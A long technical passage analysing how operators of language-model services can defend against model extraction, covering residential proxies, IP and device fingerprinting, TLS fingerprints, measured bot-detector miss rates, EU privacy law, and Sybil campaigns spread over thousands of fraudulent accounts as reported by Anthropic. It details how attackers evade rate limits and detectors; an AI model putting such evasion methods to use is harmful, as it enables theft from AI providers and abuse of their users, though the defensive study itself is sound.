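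A limit on each address does almost nothing against a pool of this size. Even a limit of one request a day per address would allow 6.1 million requests a day from the pool that IPIDEA advertised. That is about sixty times the 100,000 prompts in the whole campaign that Google reported against Gemini. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* describes attacks in which each address may send only one malicious request a day, mixed in with the household's own traffic. It says leading web firewalls detected less than 10% of the requests in some of these attacks. hCaptcha sells a competing way of stopping bots, so its examples may not be typical.

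Blocking an address after the fact also does little to stop the attacker, who has already finished with it, but it can affect the family still using it. Google (2026) warns that owners of infected devices may find their own traffic flagged as suspicious or blocked.

In January 2026 Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled IPIDEA's infected devices and set up automatic protection for Android users, Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports. Cloudflare and two other companies helped, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*, and the operation removed millions of devices from the pool. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses. Its examples are break-ins and password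 guessing, not extraction from language models.

The effect on the market was smaller than one would expect from the number of devices. When Google acted against another network, NetNut, in July 2026, it reported having learned from IPIDEA that operators that lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and continue as resellers. Google estimated that NetNut had at least two million devices, and counted 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut addresses in one week of June. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, says that every major takedown has caused temporary disruption, after which the networks have regrown. Language model operators can therefore expect a takedown to bring some temporary relief.

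Proxies are less useful against a service that requires a login. If the operator counts requests by account, an account that uses 1,000 addresses still has one allowance. An account that moves between 20 countries in an hour may be easier to notice than one that stays in one place. Proxies help the attacker most on chat pages that don't require a login, and when they hide the connection between accounts that would otherwise share an address.

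### Cloud servers and resellers

Websites meant for human readers often block data centres, on the theory that people browse from homes, offices and phones, while bots run on rented servers. This works badly for a language model's API, because most software that uses the API also runs on rented servers. A hospital's transcription system and an attacker's harvesting script may run in the same cloud company's data centre.

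Some attack traffic does come from cloud providers. *Aggregated Rate Limiting Defends Against Large-Scale and DDoS Attacks* (McDougall, 2025) describes how Akamai, a content delivery network, began counting requests across a much broader scope. A large hotel group then discovered millions of malicious requests it had missed, including some from coordinated activity by cloud providers. Akamai sells this product, and its examples concern attempts to overload websites. A hotel can also assume that few of its guests book rooms from a data centre, whereas a language model operator that added up all requests from one cloud company would mostly be counting its own customers.

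A cloud company can also give a server's address to another customer after the server is shut down, and some cloud services send many customers' traffic through the same addresses. An operator can instead ask each business customer which addresses its servers use and reject that customer's API key from any other address. This makes a stolen key much less useful without affecting anyone else, though it would be a nuisance for customers whose addresses change often. It doesn't stop a customer from using its own servers to extract data from the model.

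Steady traffic from a data centre is more suspicious on a chat page, because the page's users are supposed to be people. But traffic from VPN users often comes through data centres too, and some of those users are employees whose companies require a VPN.

Some requests reach the model's developer through another company. When a customer buys access through a cloud reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's IP address, and blocking it would cut off all of the reseller's customers. The travel company with 50,000 chatbot users presents the same problem. In both cases, the developer has to send the intermediary a report with times and request numbers, and rely on that company to act.

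### When to block an address, limit it or only take note

Blocking an address is justified when an attack is under way, almost all of the address's traffic belongs to the attack, and the operator has checked that it isn't a gateway, a VPN or a cloud service. The block should be short. Li and Freeman found that 66% of the user-address pairs they saw on one day on IPv4, and 84% on IPv6, had not appeared in the previous 27 days. A block of a few hours to a day, renewed if the attack continues, stops most of the traffic that a longer one would and is much less likely to affect the next subscriber to use the address.

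When a flood of traffic is meant to knock a service offline, Ramanathan and colleagues advise operators to block every address on a denial-of-service list, even shared ones, because otherwise nobody may be able to use the service. Extraction rarely puts the service itself at risk. For uses that need more accuracy, the researchers suggest putting reused addresses on a separate "greylist" for gentler treatment. On a chat page, that could mean asking the visitor to log in or solve a puzzle.

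A lower rate limit suits a shared address when visitors don't log in and the operator can't count requests by account. The operator can base the limit on how many people normally use the address, so that a university with 3,000 students gets a higher limit than a house. If visitors do log in, the operator can limit the suspected account instead of the address.

For proxies, VPNs and cloud servers, the address is best used as one piece of evidence. Take an account that has a 3% chance of extracting data, judging by its queries, and that connects through a known residential proxy. Suppose that 20% of attackers and 2% of innocent customers do so, and that this is unrelated to how their queries look. The chance that the account is extracting data is then

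$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.20}{0.03 \times 0.20 + 0.97 \times 0.02} \approx 24\%.$$

Under the invented figures used earlier for choosing a response, a 24% chance would justify capping the account's output, but not demanding verification, which requires 25%, or suspending the account, which requires 75%. If one customer in a thousand is an attacker, a proxy address alone, without the queries, raises the chance to only about 1%.

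## Blocking devices by their fingerprints

An attacker who moves to another IP address usually stays on the same computer. If the operator can recognise that computer by its device fingerprint, it can block the attacker on any connection while still serving other people who share the same IP address. This is most useful on chat pages that don't require a login, where the operator has no account to suspend. But many devices have similar fingerprints, and nearly all fingerprints change over time.

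### Building and matching a fingerprint

A website can recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a small file stored on the user's device, but users can delete cookies. Fingerprinting does not need to store anything in the browser, as *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019) points out, so the user has nothing to delete.

Every request sends the operator some of the device's traits, including its IP address and the User-Agent, a line of text that names the browser and operating system. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, calls the use of such traits passive fingerprinting. The operator can learn more only by having the web page run a script that queries the browser.

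| Trait | What it reflects | How the operator obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent | Browser and operating system | Arrives with each request |
| Languages and time zone | The user's settings and location | Request headers and a script |
| Screen resolution | The display | A script |
| Fonts | Installed software | A script that measures test text |
| Canvas image | Browser, fonts and graphics hardware | A script that has the browser draw a picture |
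| IP address | The internet connection | Arrives with each request |
| TLS handshake | The client's encryption software | Arrives when the connection opens |

Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, collected 17 traits for each browser fingerprint. Their script tested for 66 fonts by having the browser display text in each one and measuring the text's size. If a font is missing, the browser substitutes another, which usually takes up a different amount of space. For the canvas image, the browser drew two sentences, some emojis and several overlapping shapes. Browsers and devices render these slightly differently, and the script could compare the results pixel by pixel.

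The quickest way to compare fingerprints is to turn all of a device's traits into one short code, called a hash. The operator puts the attacker's hash on its blocklist and refuses any device that produces it. But if the attacker's browser updates, the hash changes completely and the block stops working.

Approximate matching compares the traits one by one. A simple version works as follows:

1. The software looks for a stored fingerprint that agrees with the new one on every trait.
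2. If it finds none, it looks for stored fingerprints that differ only in ways that one device could plausibly change, such as a newer version of the same browser.
3. If one candidate remains, the software treats the two as the same device. If several remain, it treats the visitor as new.

In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, Eckersley tested a simple method of approximate matching on the browser fingerprints of people who visited a test site in early 2010, and 99.1% of its guesses were correct. In *FP-STALKER*, Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018) built two versions of software that matches fingerprints. One uses only fixed rules and is faster, while the other adds machine learning to improve accuracy.

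### How many devices share a fingerprint

If a share $p$ of all devices has a particular fingerprint, that fingerprint carries

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of information. Each bit halves the number of devices it could belong to, so a fingerprint that one device in eight has carries three bits. Among $N$ devices, the number that share it is about

$$N p = N \cdot 2^{-I}.$$

Eckersley's fingerprints carried at least 18.1 bits on average. At 18 bits, $p$ is one in 262,144, so about 381 of a service's 100 million devices would match. A block aimed at one attacker would therefore shut out about 380 other devices. A fingerprint would need 27 bits to bring the expected number of matches below one. Even then, the chance that no other device shares it would be about $e^{-Np}$, or slightly under half.

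An operator can't calculate the total information in a fingerprint by adding up the bits for each trait, because the traits overlap. The canvas image, for example, depends partly on the browser and operating system, which the User-Agent also reports, so the User-Agent adds less to it than its own bits would suggest. In the French data that Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected, the User-Agent averaged 7.2 bits, the fonts 6.9 and the canvas image 8.5, which add up to 22.6. But in that sample of about two million, complete fingerprints could average at most 21 bits, even if every one were unique.

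Some fingerprints are also much more common than the average suggests, especially on phones. People buy the same few phone models and can change little about them, so phones look more alike than computers do. The most common mobile fingerprint in the French data accounted for 13,241 of about 251,000, or 5.3%, so it carries only 4.2 bits of identifying information. If a service had a million phones with the same mix of fingerprints, blocking that one would cut off about 53,000 of them. About 59% of the mobile fingerprints were in groups of more than 50 identical ones, compared with 8% of those from computers.

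Before blocking a fingerprint, an operator can count how many of its visitors had it in the past month. It can also block only the combination of a fingerprint and an IP address. Eckersley estimates that a fingerprint of 15 to 20 bits will almost always single out one browser if the operator knows its address, or even just its network. Behind a gateway with 1,000 users, a 15-bit fingerprint would match 0.03 other devices on average. Matches are likely to be more common in a workplace that installs identical software on all its computers. An attacker who changes address escapes a block on the combination.

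### Why uniqueness differed between samples

Eckersley found that 83.6% of 470,161 browsers had a unique fingerprint. Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected 2,067,942 fingerprints on a popular French website between December 2016 and June 2017 and found that only 33.6% were unique.

The earlier AmIUnique study found that 89.4% of fingerprints were unique in a sample of 118,934. In the larger dataset collected by Gómez-Boix and colleagues, only 35.7% of fingerprints from computers and 18.5% of those from phones were unique. Sample size explains part of the gap, because a fingerprint that is unique among a thousand devices may have many matches among a million. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew random samples of 118,934 from their data, the shares rose to 56% for computers and 29% for phones.

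The audiences also differed. Eckersley's visitors had come to a site about browser tracking and were unusually interested in privacy, so they may have customised their browsers more than most people do. The French visitors were reading a weather forecast or political news, and 98% of them were in the same time zone. Time zone therefore carried only 0.16 bits in the French sample, compared with 3.04 in Eckersley's. It would presumably be more useful for telling apart the users of a chatbot with a worldwide audience.

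Browsers also changed between the two studies. In 2010 many still ran plugins such as Flash and Java, and the list of installed plugins was the most revealing trait. Browser makers have since removed most plugins. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues simulated computers with identical plugins, the share of unique fingerprints fell from 35.7% to 16.5%.

Newer features may give operators some of that information back. WebGPU lets web pages run calculations on a device's graphics chip, and *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how browsers responded to a set of test calculations. All 1,095 completed records had different WebGPU signatures, which added 7.1 bits to what the browser and operating system already revealed. But a sample of 1,095 can't demonstrate more than about ten bits, so the signatures might not remain unique among millions of users. Websites seem to make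 little use of WebGPU so far. Santos-Grueiro checked the 10,000 most popular sites and saw none run such calculations while the page loaded.

*SoK* concludes that it is still unclear whether published findings on uniqueness hold for other devices, other populations and real browsing. An operator would do better to measure uniqueness among its own visitors than to rely on either 83.6% or 33.6%.

### How long a device stays recognisable

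A fingerprint can change when the browser updates, the user installs a font or the device moves to another time zone. Of the 8,833 people who accepted cookies and returned to Eckersley's site over more than a day, 37.4% had at least one change. That may be too high for ordinary browsing, because the site told visitors how unique their browsers were, which encouraged them to experiment with their settings. But *SoK* reports that 80% of browser fingerprints change within ten days. An operator that relies on exact matching could therefore lose track of four in five blocked devices in that time, even if their owners didn't try to evade the block.

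A changed fingerprint can also let an attacker escape a block while innocent devices stay blocked. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took fingerprints that more than 50 devices shared and altered one trait, such as the list of fonts or languages. On computers, over 85% of these fingerprints became unique. If an attacker's fingerprint changed this way, the blocklist would still contain the old one, and the operator would keep refusing the innocent devices that matched it.

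Approximate matching can follow a browser for longer. Vastel and colleagues tested their software, *FP-STALKER*, on 98,598 fingerprints from 1,905 browsers. It could follow a browser for 54 days on average, and it followed 26% of browsers for more than 100 days. A popular chatbot, however, has millions of visitors, so many more of them would look like a known device whose fingerprint had changed slightly. The software would then have to leave more visitors unmatched or accept more false matches.

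Graphics signatures can also change over time. Santos-Grueiro found that parts of the WebGPU signature stayed the same within a single run, but exact matches were less reliable when a browser returned later. Given these results, a device block should probably expire after a few weeks at most, unless the operator sees new evidence of extraction.

### Chat pages and APIs

A chat page can run a script to collect fonts, screen size and a canvas image. A program that uses an API doesn't open a web page, so the operator gets only the IP address, the request headers and details of the encrypted connection.

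A client opens a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, by listing the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional features it supports. These details can form a TLS fingerprint. JA3, a common fingerprint format, joins several of the lists and hashes the result. Some browsers later began sending their optional features in random order, so one browser could produce many JA3 hashes. JA4, a newer format, avoids this by sorting the lists first.

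JA3 and JA4 identify client software, not individual machines. The lists they use come from the program's encryption library, and every copy of the same version with the same settings normally sends the same lists. Two strangers who install the same release of a Python library on the same kind of cloud server will usually have the same fingerprint. Cloud companies add to this similarity by offering ready-made operating system images that thousands of customers use.

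Suppose 30% of a provider's 50,000 API customers connect with the same library on the same system. Their shared TLS fingerprint carries only 1.7 bits of identifying information, and blocking it would cut off all 15,000 of them. The attacker's API key is a much better target because it belongs to one customer.

A TLS fingerprint can still help an operator notice that a key may have been stolen. If a hospital's key has always been used with one Python library and is suddenly used with different software in another country, the operator has reason to suspect theft, though the hospital may have changed contractors.

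Many websites already block particular types of client. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) compared how sites treated Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, with and without a visible window. Programs often run browsers without a window, which is called headless mode. Of 6,936 comparable sites, 772 blocked only headless Chromium and 14 blocked only the normal version. For Firefox, the numbers were 15 and 12.

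This sort of block can suit a chat page, since people don't normally chat through a headless browser. But it will also affect researchers who study websites and companies that run automated tests on their own pages. The operator would need to offer them another means of access, such as a registered account or an API key.

### How often bots pass commercial detectors

Operators can buy fingerprint-based bot detection instead of building it. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two such products, DataDome and BotD, on traffic they knew to be automated. They bought visits from 20 services that sell bot traffic and sent each service to a separate copy of a website, with a different random string in its web address. The site ignored requests without one of these strings, so the researchers could be confident that the remaining requests came from bots and could tell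 which service had sent each one.

Between September and November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests. DataDome missed 44.56% of them and BotD missed 52.93%, though their makers advertised accuracy of 99% and 99.5%. The miss rates varied widely by bot service. DataDome missed 2.56% of requests from one service and 97.12% from another, although the second service sent only 382 requests. BotD missed every request from three of the services.

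Venugopalan and colleagues then looked for requests that described an impossible device, such as an iPhone with a screen size that no iPhone has. They grouped related traits, looked for values that occurred in implausibly many combinations, and wrote rules against the impossible pairs. A second set of rules compared requests over time, since a device that returns with the same cookie should not have a different processor.

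| Method | Bot requests detected with DataDome | Bot requests detected with BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With checks for contradictions over time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With checks for contradictions within a request | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With both types of check | 76.88% | 70.86% |

The checks caught almost half of the requests that each product had missed, and nearly all of the improvement came from finding contradictions within a single request. This is useful for an operator because such a check needs no history, so it works on the first visit. Even with the checks, 23% of the bot requests got past DataDome and 29% got past BotD.

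The researchers derived the rules from 80% of the data and tested them on the rest to see whether they would work on new requests. The detection rate fell by less than half a percentage point. However, the test requests came from the same 20 services, so bots from an unfamiliar source might evade the rules more often.

None of these bots was extracting data from a language model. Their customers wanted to inflate advertisement views, which a bot can do by loading a page. An attacker harvesting a model's answers may be willing to spend more on avoiding detection, but also has to send thousands of queries, which give the operator more evidence. The test therefore doesn't show how many harvesters would pass, but it is a good reason not to rely on a vendor's advertised accuracy.

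The researchers also asked students at their university to visit the site. The rules correctly passed 96.84% of 2,206 requests and wrongly flagged about 70. The researchers think these probably came from students experimenting with software that changes the User-Agent. At that error rate, if bots sent 1,000 of a chat page's one million daily requests, the rules would flag more than 31,000 legitimate requests, and at most about 3% of flags would be correct.

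People who protect their privacy can be more likely to trigger the rules. The Tor browser hides a user's location by relaying traffic through other computers, and the rules flagged every request from it because the time zone didn't match the location of the IP address. Brave, another privacy-focused browser, set off some of the checks over time. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false alarms. Venugopalan and colleagues recommend giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, instead of blocking them. The site can store a correct answer in a cookie so that the visitor doesn't have to solve a puzzle each time.

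### Privacy law

An operator with users in the European Union has to comply with two laws. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data, which can include both IP addresses and device fingerprints. The operator needs a legal basis to process them, and security work usually relies on legitimate interests. Under that basis, the operator must have a legitimate purpose, need the data to achieve it, and check that users' rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

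Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive also requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their device or accesses information already there. Consent is not needed if the sole purpose of the access is to transmit a communication, or if the access is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its final guidelines on the scope of Article 5(3) in October 2024 (EDPB, 2024). The guidelines expand on a 2014 opinion about device fingerprinting. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice*, a law firm's summary of the earlier draft, lists fingerprinting and certain kinds of IP tracking among the practices covered. It adds that access can require consent even when the operator stores nothing on the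 device.

Some lawyers consider the EDPB's reading too broad. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that the wide definitions of "storage", "information" and "access" may have unintended consequences, and a later update to the article found that the final version changed little. LexisNexis' *EDPB's final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) 'cookie rule' Guidelines* (2024) describes the EDPB's approach as extremely expansive and discusses differences between member states. An operator may therefore need separate advice for France and Germany.

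To comply with EU and French rules, Gómez-Boix and colleagues collected fingerprints only from visitors who accepted cookies. The same restriction would work poorly in a security system, because it would miss every attacker who refused.

Operators can argue that fingerprinting falls under the exception for a service the user requested. Someone who opens a chatbot presumably wants it to be secure and available, and the operator may be unable to provide that while bots overload it or extract other users' documents. If the operator couldn't use fingerprints, it might make everyone log in, which could require more personal data.

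The argument against an exemption is that users ask for answers, not for help protecting the operator's model from competitors. The exemption also requires strict necessity, and an operator that can limit accounts or give the model access to fewer documents may not need fingerprints. The operator would have to examine every visitor's device to find a few attackers, and it could later use the same data for advertising. The case for an exemption therefore seems stronger when extraction threatens patients' records than when it threatens only the operator's commercial lead.

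Venugopalan and colleagues point out that bot detection only has to establish whether a program sent a request, while tracking has to identify the user. An operator detecting bots can check the device traits in a request for contradictions and then delete them. But to block a device it discovers later, the operator must already have been storing everyone's fingerprints, which is harder to describe as strictly necessary.

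In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. For personal data, the proposal would exempt operators from needing consent when access is necessary to maintain or restore the security of a service the user has requested. This would help operators that use fingerprints to stop break-ins, but it is less clear that distillation threatens a service's security. Operators can rely on the exemption only once the European Parliament and the Council have adopted it.

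Even if the operator were exempt from obtaining consent, the GDPR would still require it to tell users what it collects and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. Most fingerprints change within ten days, so keeping them for a year would be hard to justify.

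## Attackers who spread extraction over many accounts

When an operator counts use by account, an attacker gains little by changing addresses or fingerprints but can gain a great deal by opening more accounts. If the operator limits or suspends each account separately, the attacker only needs enough accounts for their combined use to reach the total it wants.

Security researchers call the use of many accounts to get around per-account limits a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many to defeat a rule that applies to each identity. John Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with each other directly. He showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such a network can prevent the attack only under unrealistic assumptions. A language model operator is a central authority, since it decides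 who gets an account, but it often identifies customers by little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card, all of which attackers can get in bulk.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

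Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. These networks split requests between Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms that also sell Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to detect.

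MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered its campaign. Anthropic then released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Lowering the accounts' limits on the old model alone would have missed that half. A sudden switch across many accounts also suggests that one party controls them, but only weakly, because plenty of ordinary customers try a new model the day it comes out.

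These figures and attributions all come from Anthropic, which did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attributions, based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

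Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting, states that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment. Neither did Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says distillation is common across the industry and calls the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that commentators in the United States were also sceptical and brought up accusations about how Anthropic collected its own training data. These objections concern Anthropic's motives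 and consistency and don't establish whether its account numbers are right.

OpenAI and Google also described extraction attempts that February. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

### Later campaigns

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the scale as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reported campaigns by other companies and raised the count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Either the campaign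 grew after the letter, or Anthropic later attributed more of the traffic to Alibaba.

The averages in the last two columns follow from Anthropic's totals and are approximate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not given | 667 | Not known |
| Alibaba, June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
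| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |

One person might send a chatbot six, 13 or 26 requests a day, and no rate limit that commercial customers could tolerate would slow down an account sending so few. The 860 requests per account on Alibaba's busiest day are more conspicuous, but a small company's ordinary application could send as many. The averages are also accurate only if every account was active for the whole period. If Anthropic was banning accounts along the way, each one was active for fewer days and sent more requests per day.

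Moonshot's traffic is also hard to recognise by its content because, according to Anthropic, it included questions from Moonshot's real customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded these questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, so the ban seems to have delayed Alibaba only briefly.

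### How many accounts shorten the delay

Under a per-entity limit of $r$ queries a minute, one account needs about $Q/r$ minutes to send $Q$ queries. With $k$ accounts working in parallel, the time falls to

$$T = \frac{Q}{kr}.$$

At one query a minute per account, a single account would take 30 years to send 16 million queries, while 24,000 accounts would take 11 hours. To make the extraction take 30 days, the operator would have to limit every account to 22 queries a day, including those of other users, since it doesn't know which accounts belong to the attacker.

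Token buckets make it easier to spread extraction over many accounts because every account starts with a full bucket. If each bucket holds 60 credits, 24,000 new accounts can send 1.44 million queries before the refill rate limits them. The average Moonshot account sent 56 requests in ten days, and it could have sent them all in one burst.

Spreading extraction over many accounts can also weaken detection. The average account in the February report sent 667 queries, fewer than half of the 1,500 that the MMD detector analyzed together in its main test. The detector can still identify an account that only extracts data using fewer queries, but it needs many when extraction is mixed with other traffic, as it was in at least one of the proxy networks.

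However, individual accounts may have differed widely from the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even 999 accounts would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges each, enough to fill two windows, and 300 accounts would have averaged more than 11,000. The rest of the 24,000 accounts would have averaged fewer than 600.

The differences within a campaign may be just as large. Suppose 20,000 of the accounts sent 100 queries each before Anthropic banned them, and the other 4,000 sent 3,500 each. The total would be 16 million and the average 667, as before. But the 4,000 heavy accounts would have done seven eighths of the extraction, and an operator that checked only accounts with at least 1,500 queries would have examined all of them. If all 24,000 accounts had sent 667 queries each, the same operator would have examined none. An operator therefore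 needs to know how queries are distributed among accounts before it gives up on checking accounts individually.

### What an account costs

Suppose an account yields $q$ queries on average before the operator stops it. The attacker then needs

$$A = \frac{Q}{q}$$

accounts. If each costs $c$, the accounts cost $cQ/q$ altogether. Stopping accounts after half as many queries doubles the attacker's bill, and so does doubling the price of an account.

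Researchers at the University of Cambridge track one part of that price. Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive the codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index follows the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

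The table applies three of these prices to an extraction of 16 million queries.

| Queries before the operator stops the account | Accounts needed | At $0.10 (UK) | At $0.26 (US) | At $4.93 (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10,667 | $1,100 | $2,800 | $53,000 |
| 667 | 24,000 | $2,400 | $6,200 | $118,000 |
| 100 | 160,000 | $16,000 | $42,000 | $789,000 |
| 10 | 1.6 million | $160,000 | $416,000 | $7.9 million |

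All but the last few of these amounts are trivial for a company that trains large models. But the index covers only the cost of the text message, and an attacker may also need a payment card, an internet connection that doesn't look suspicious, and someone to write and maintain the software that runs the accounts. The averages are for services such as TikTok, Amazon and Spotify, so a verification for a chatbot may cost more or less.

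When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers have to pay for failures, a nominal price of $0.26 comes to $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to SIM cards. Many platforms now reject virtual numbers from bulk providers, but they can't easily distinguish a physical card from an ordinary phone company from any other customer's.

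The largest expense the index omits is the fee for using the model. The run that recovered most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 1.4 cents a request. At that price, 16 million requests would cost about $228,000, more than thirty times as much as 24,000 American verifications. If an attacker pays a fee of $m$ per query, the accounts cost as much as the answers only when

$$q = \frac{c}{m}.$$

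If an account costs $0.26, the operator would have to block it after 18 queries to double the attacker's costs, while blocking it after 345 queries would be enough if it costs $4.93. This calculation changes if the attacker doesn't pay for the queries. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen cards and stolen API keys, in which case other people pay.

Opening accounts also takes time. An attacker who opens $a$ accounts a day and gets $q$ queries from each can send at most $aq$ queries a day in the long run, however generous the rate limit. With 500 new accounts a day and 667 queries from each, 16 million queries take 48 days. If the operator stops each account after 100 queries, the same number takes 320 days. The attacker could open accounts faster, but Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, lists a very large number of new accounts appearing at once among the signs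 of extraction, according to Adevărul.

### D-ADD and its window of 64 queries

To make $q$ small, an operator needs a detector that works on very few queries. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, proposed one for image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes:

1. For each class, the operator stores the average and the spread of the model's internal features for its training images.
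2. For each account, the software keeps a window of the latest queries, 16 or 32 of them in most of the tests.
3. When a new image arrives, the software compares the window with the stored values, class by class, and adds up the differences.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the account gets a random label instead of the model's answer.

In one test, an attacker used pictures from a different collection to copy a model that recognises ten kinds of object. The copy reached 87% accuracy without the defence and 12% with it, little better than guessing. The original model's accuracy stayed at 94%.

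Mei and colleagues say their method is less vulnerable to Sybil attacks than detectors that use an account's whole history. They estimate that copying a model takes 6 million queries with the KnockoffNets attack and 20 million with attacks that generate their own images. They argue that with a window of 64 or fewer queries, an attacker would need thousands of accounts. If an account becomes useless after 64 queries, $Q/q$ gives far more than thousands, about 94,000 accounts for KnockoffNets and 313,000 for the attacks that generate images.

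But much smaller attacks succeeded in their own experiments. Without the defence, KnockoffNets copied a handwritten-digit model to 97% accuracy with 60,000 queries. An attacker limited to 64 queries per account would need 938 accounts to send that many.

The researchers did not test any attack that used several accounts. Their software fills each new account's window with training images so that honest newcomers get correct answers from the start. This also makes an attacker's first few queries look less suspicious than they are, so someone who kept switching to new accounts might collect correct labels, though how many is unknown.

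The method also relies on ordinary users' images resembling the training data more than an attacker's do. There is no obvious equivalent for a large language model, which has no short list of classes and whose training data covers almost every subject. Even if D-ADD did force attackers to use thousands of accounts, that might not stop them, since the campaigns in Anthropic's February report used about 24,000.

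### Linking accounts and limiting the group

The most direct defense against a Sybil attack is to work out which accounts belong together and give them one shared limit, $R$. The delay is then $Q/R$, no matter how many accounts the group contains.

Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. An operator can link any two accounts that share such a trait and look for clusters. Linking also helps detection, because the operator can judge the group's queries together. Three average accounts from the February report would fill a window of 1,500 queries.

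An operator has to find nearly all of the accounts to get most of the benefit. If it links a share $s$ of $k$ accounts, the others keep their full limits, and the extraction takes

$$T = \frac{Q}{R + (1-s)kr}.$$

Suppose an attacker with 1,000 accounts wants a million answers, and both the individual limit and the group limit are 60 queries an hour.

| Share of accounts linked | Queries an hour | Time for a million |
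|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 17 hours |
| 90% | 6,060 | 7 days |
| 99% | 660 | 9 weeks |
| All | 60 | Almost 2 years |

When the operator has found 990 of 1,000 accounts, or 99%, the ten it misses send ten times as much as the 990 it has found. A week may still be long enough to act, and the operator can use that time to look for the remaining accounts.

Looser rules for linking accounts catch more of the attacker's accounts, but they also treat some innocent customers as one user. A university may pay for 300 researchers' accounts with one card. Students in the same course may send nearly identical questions in the hour before a deadline. If either group has to share one person's allowance, the service becomes useless to them.

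On a large service, many unrelated accounts match by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a trait matches one unrelated pair in a billion, the operator gets 500 false links, which it can review by hand. If it matches one in 500,000, the operator gets a million false links, or an average of two per account. If those links are random, they connect about 80% of all accounts into a single cluster, because A matches B, B matches C, and so on. An operator should therefore require at least two independent traits before linking accounts, and should be suspicious of any group connected only by one shared card or address.

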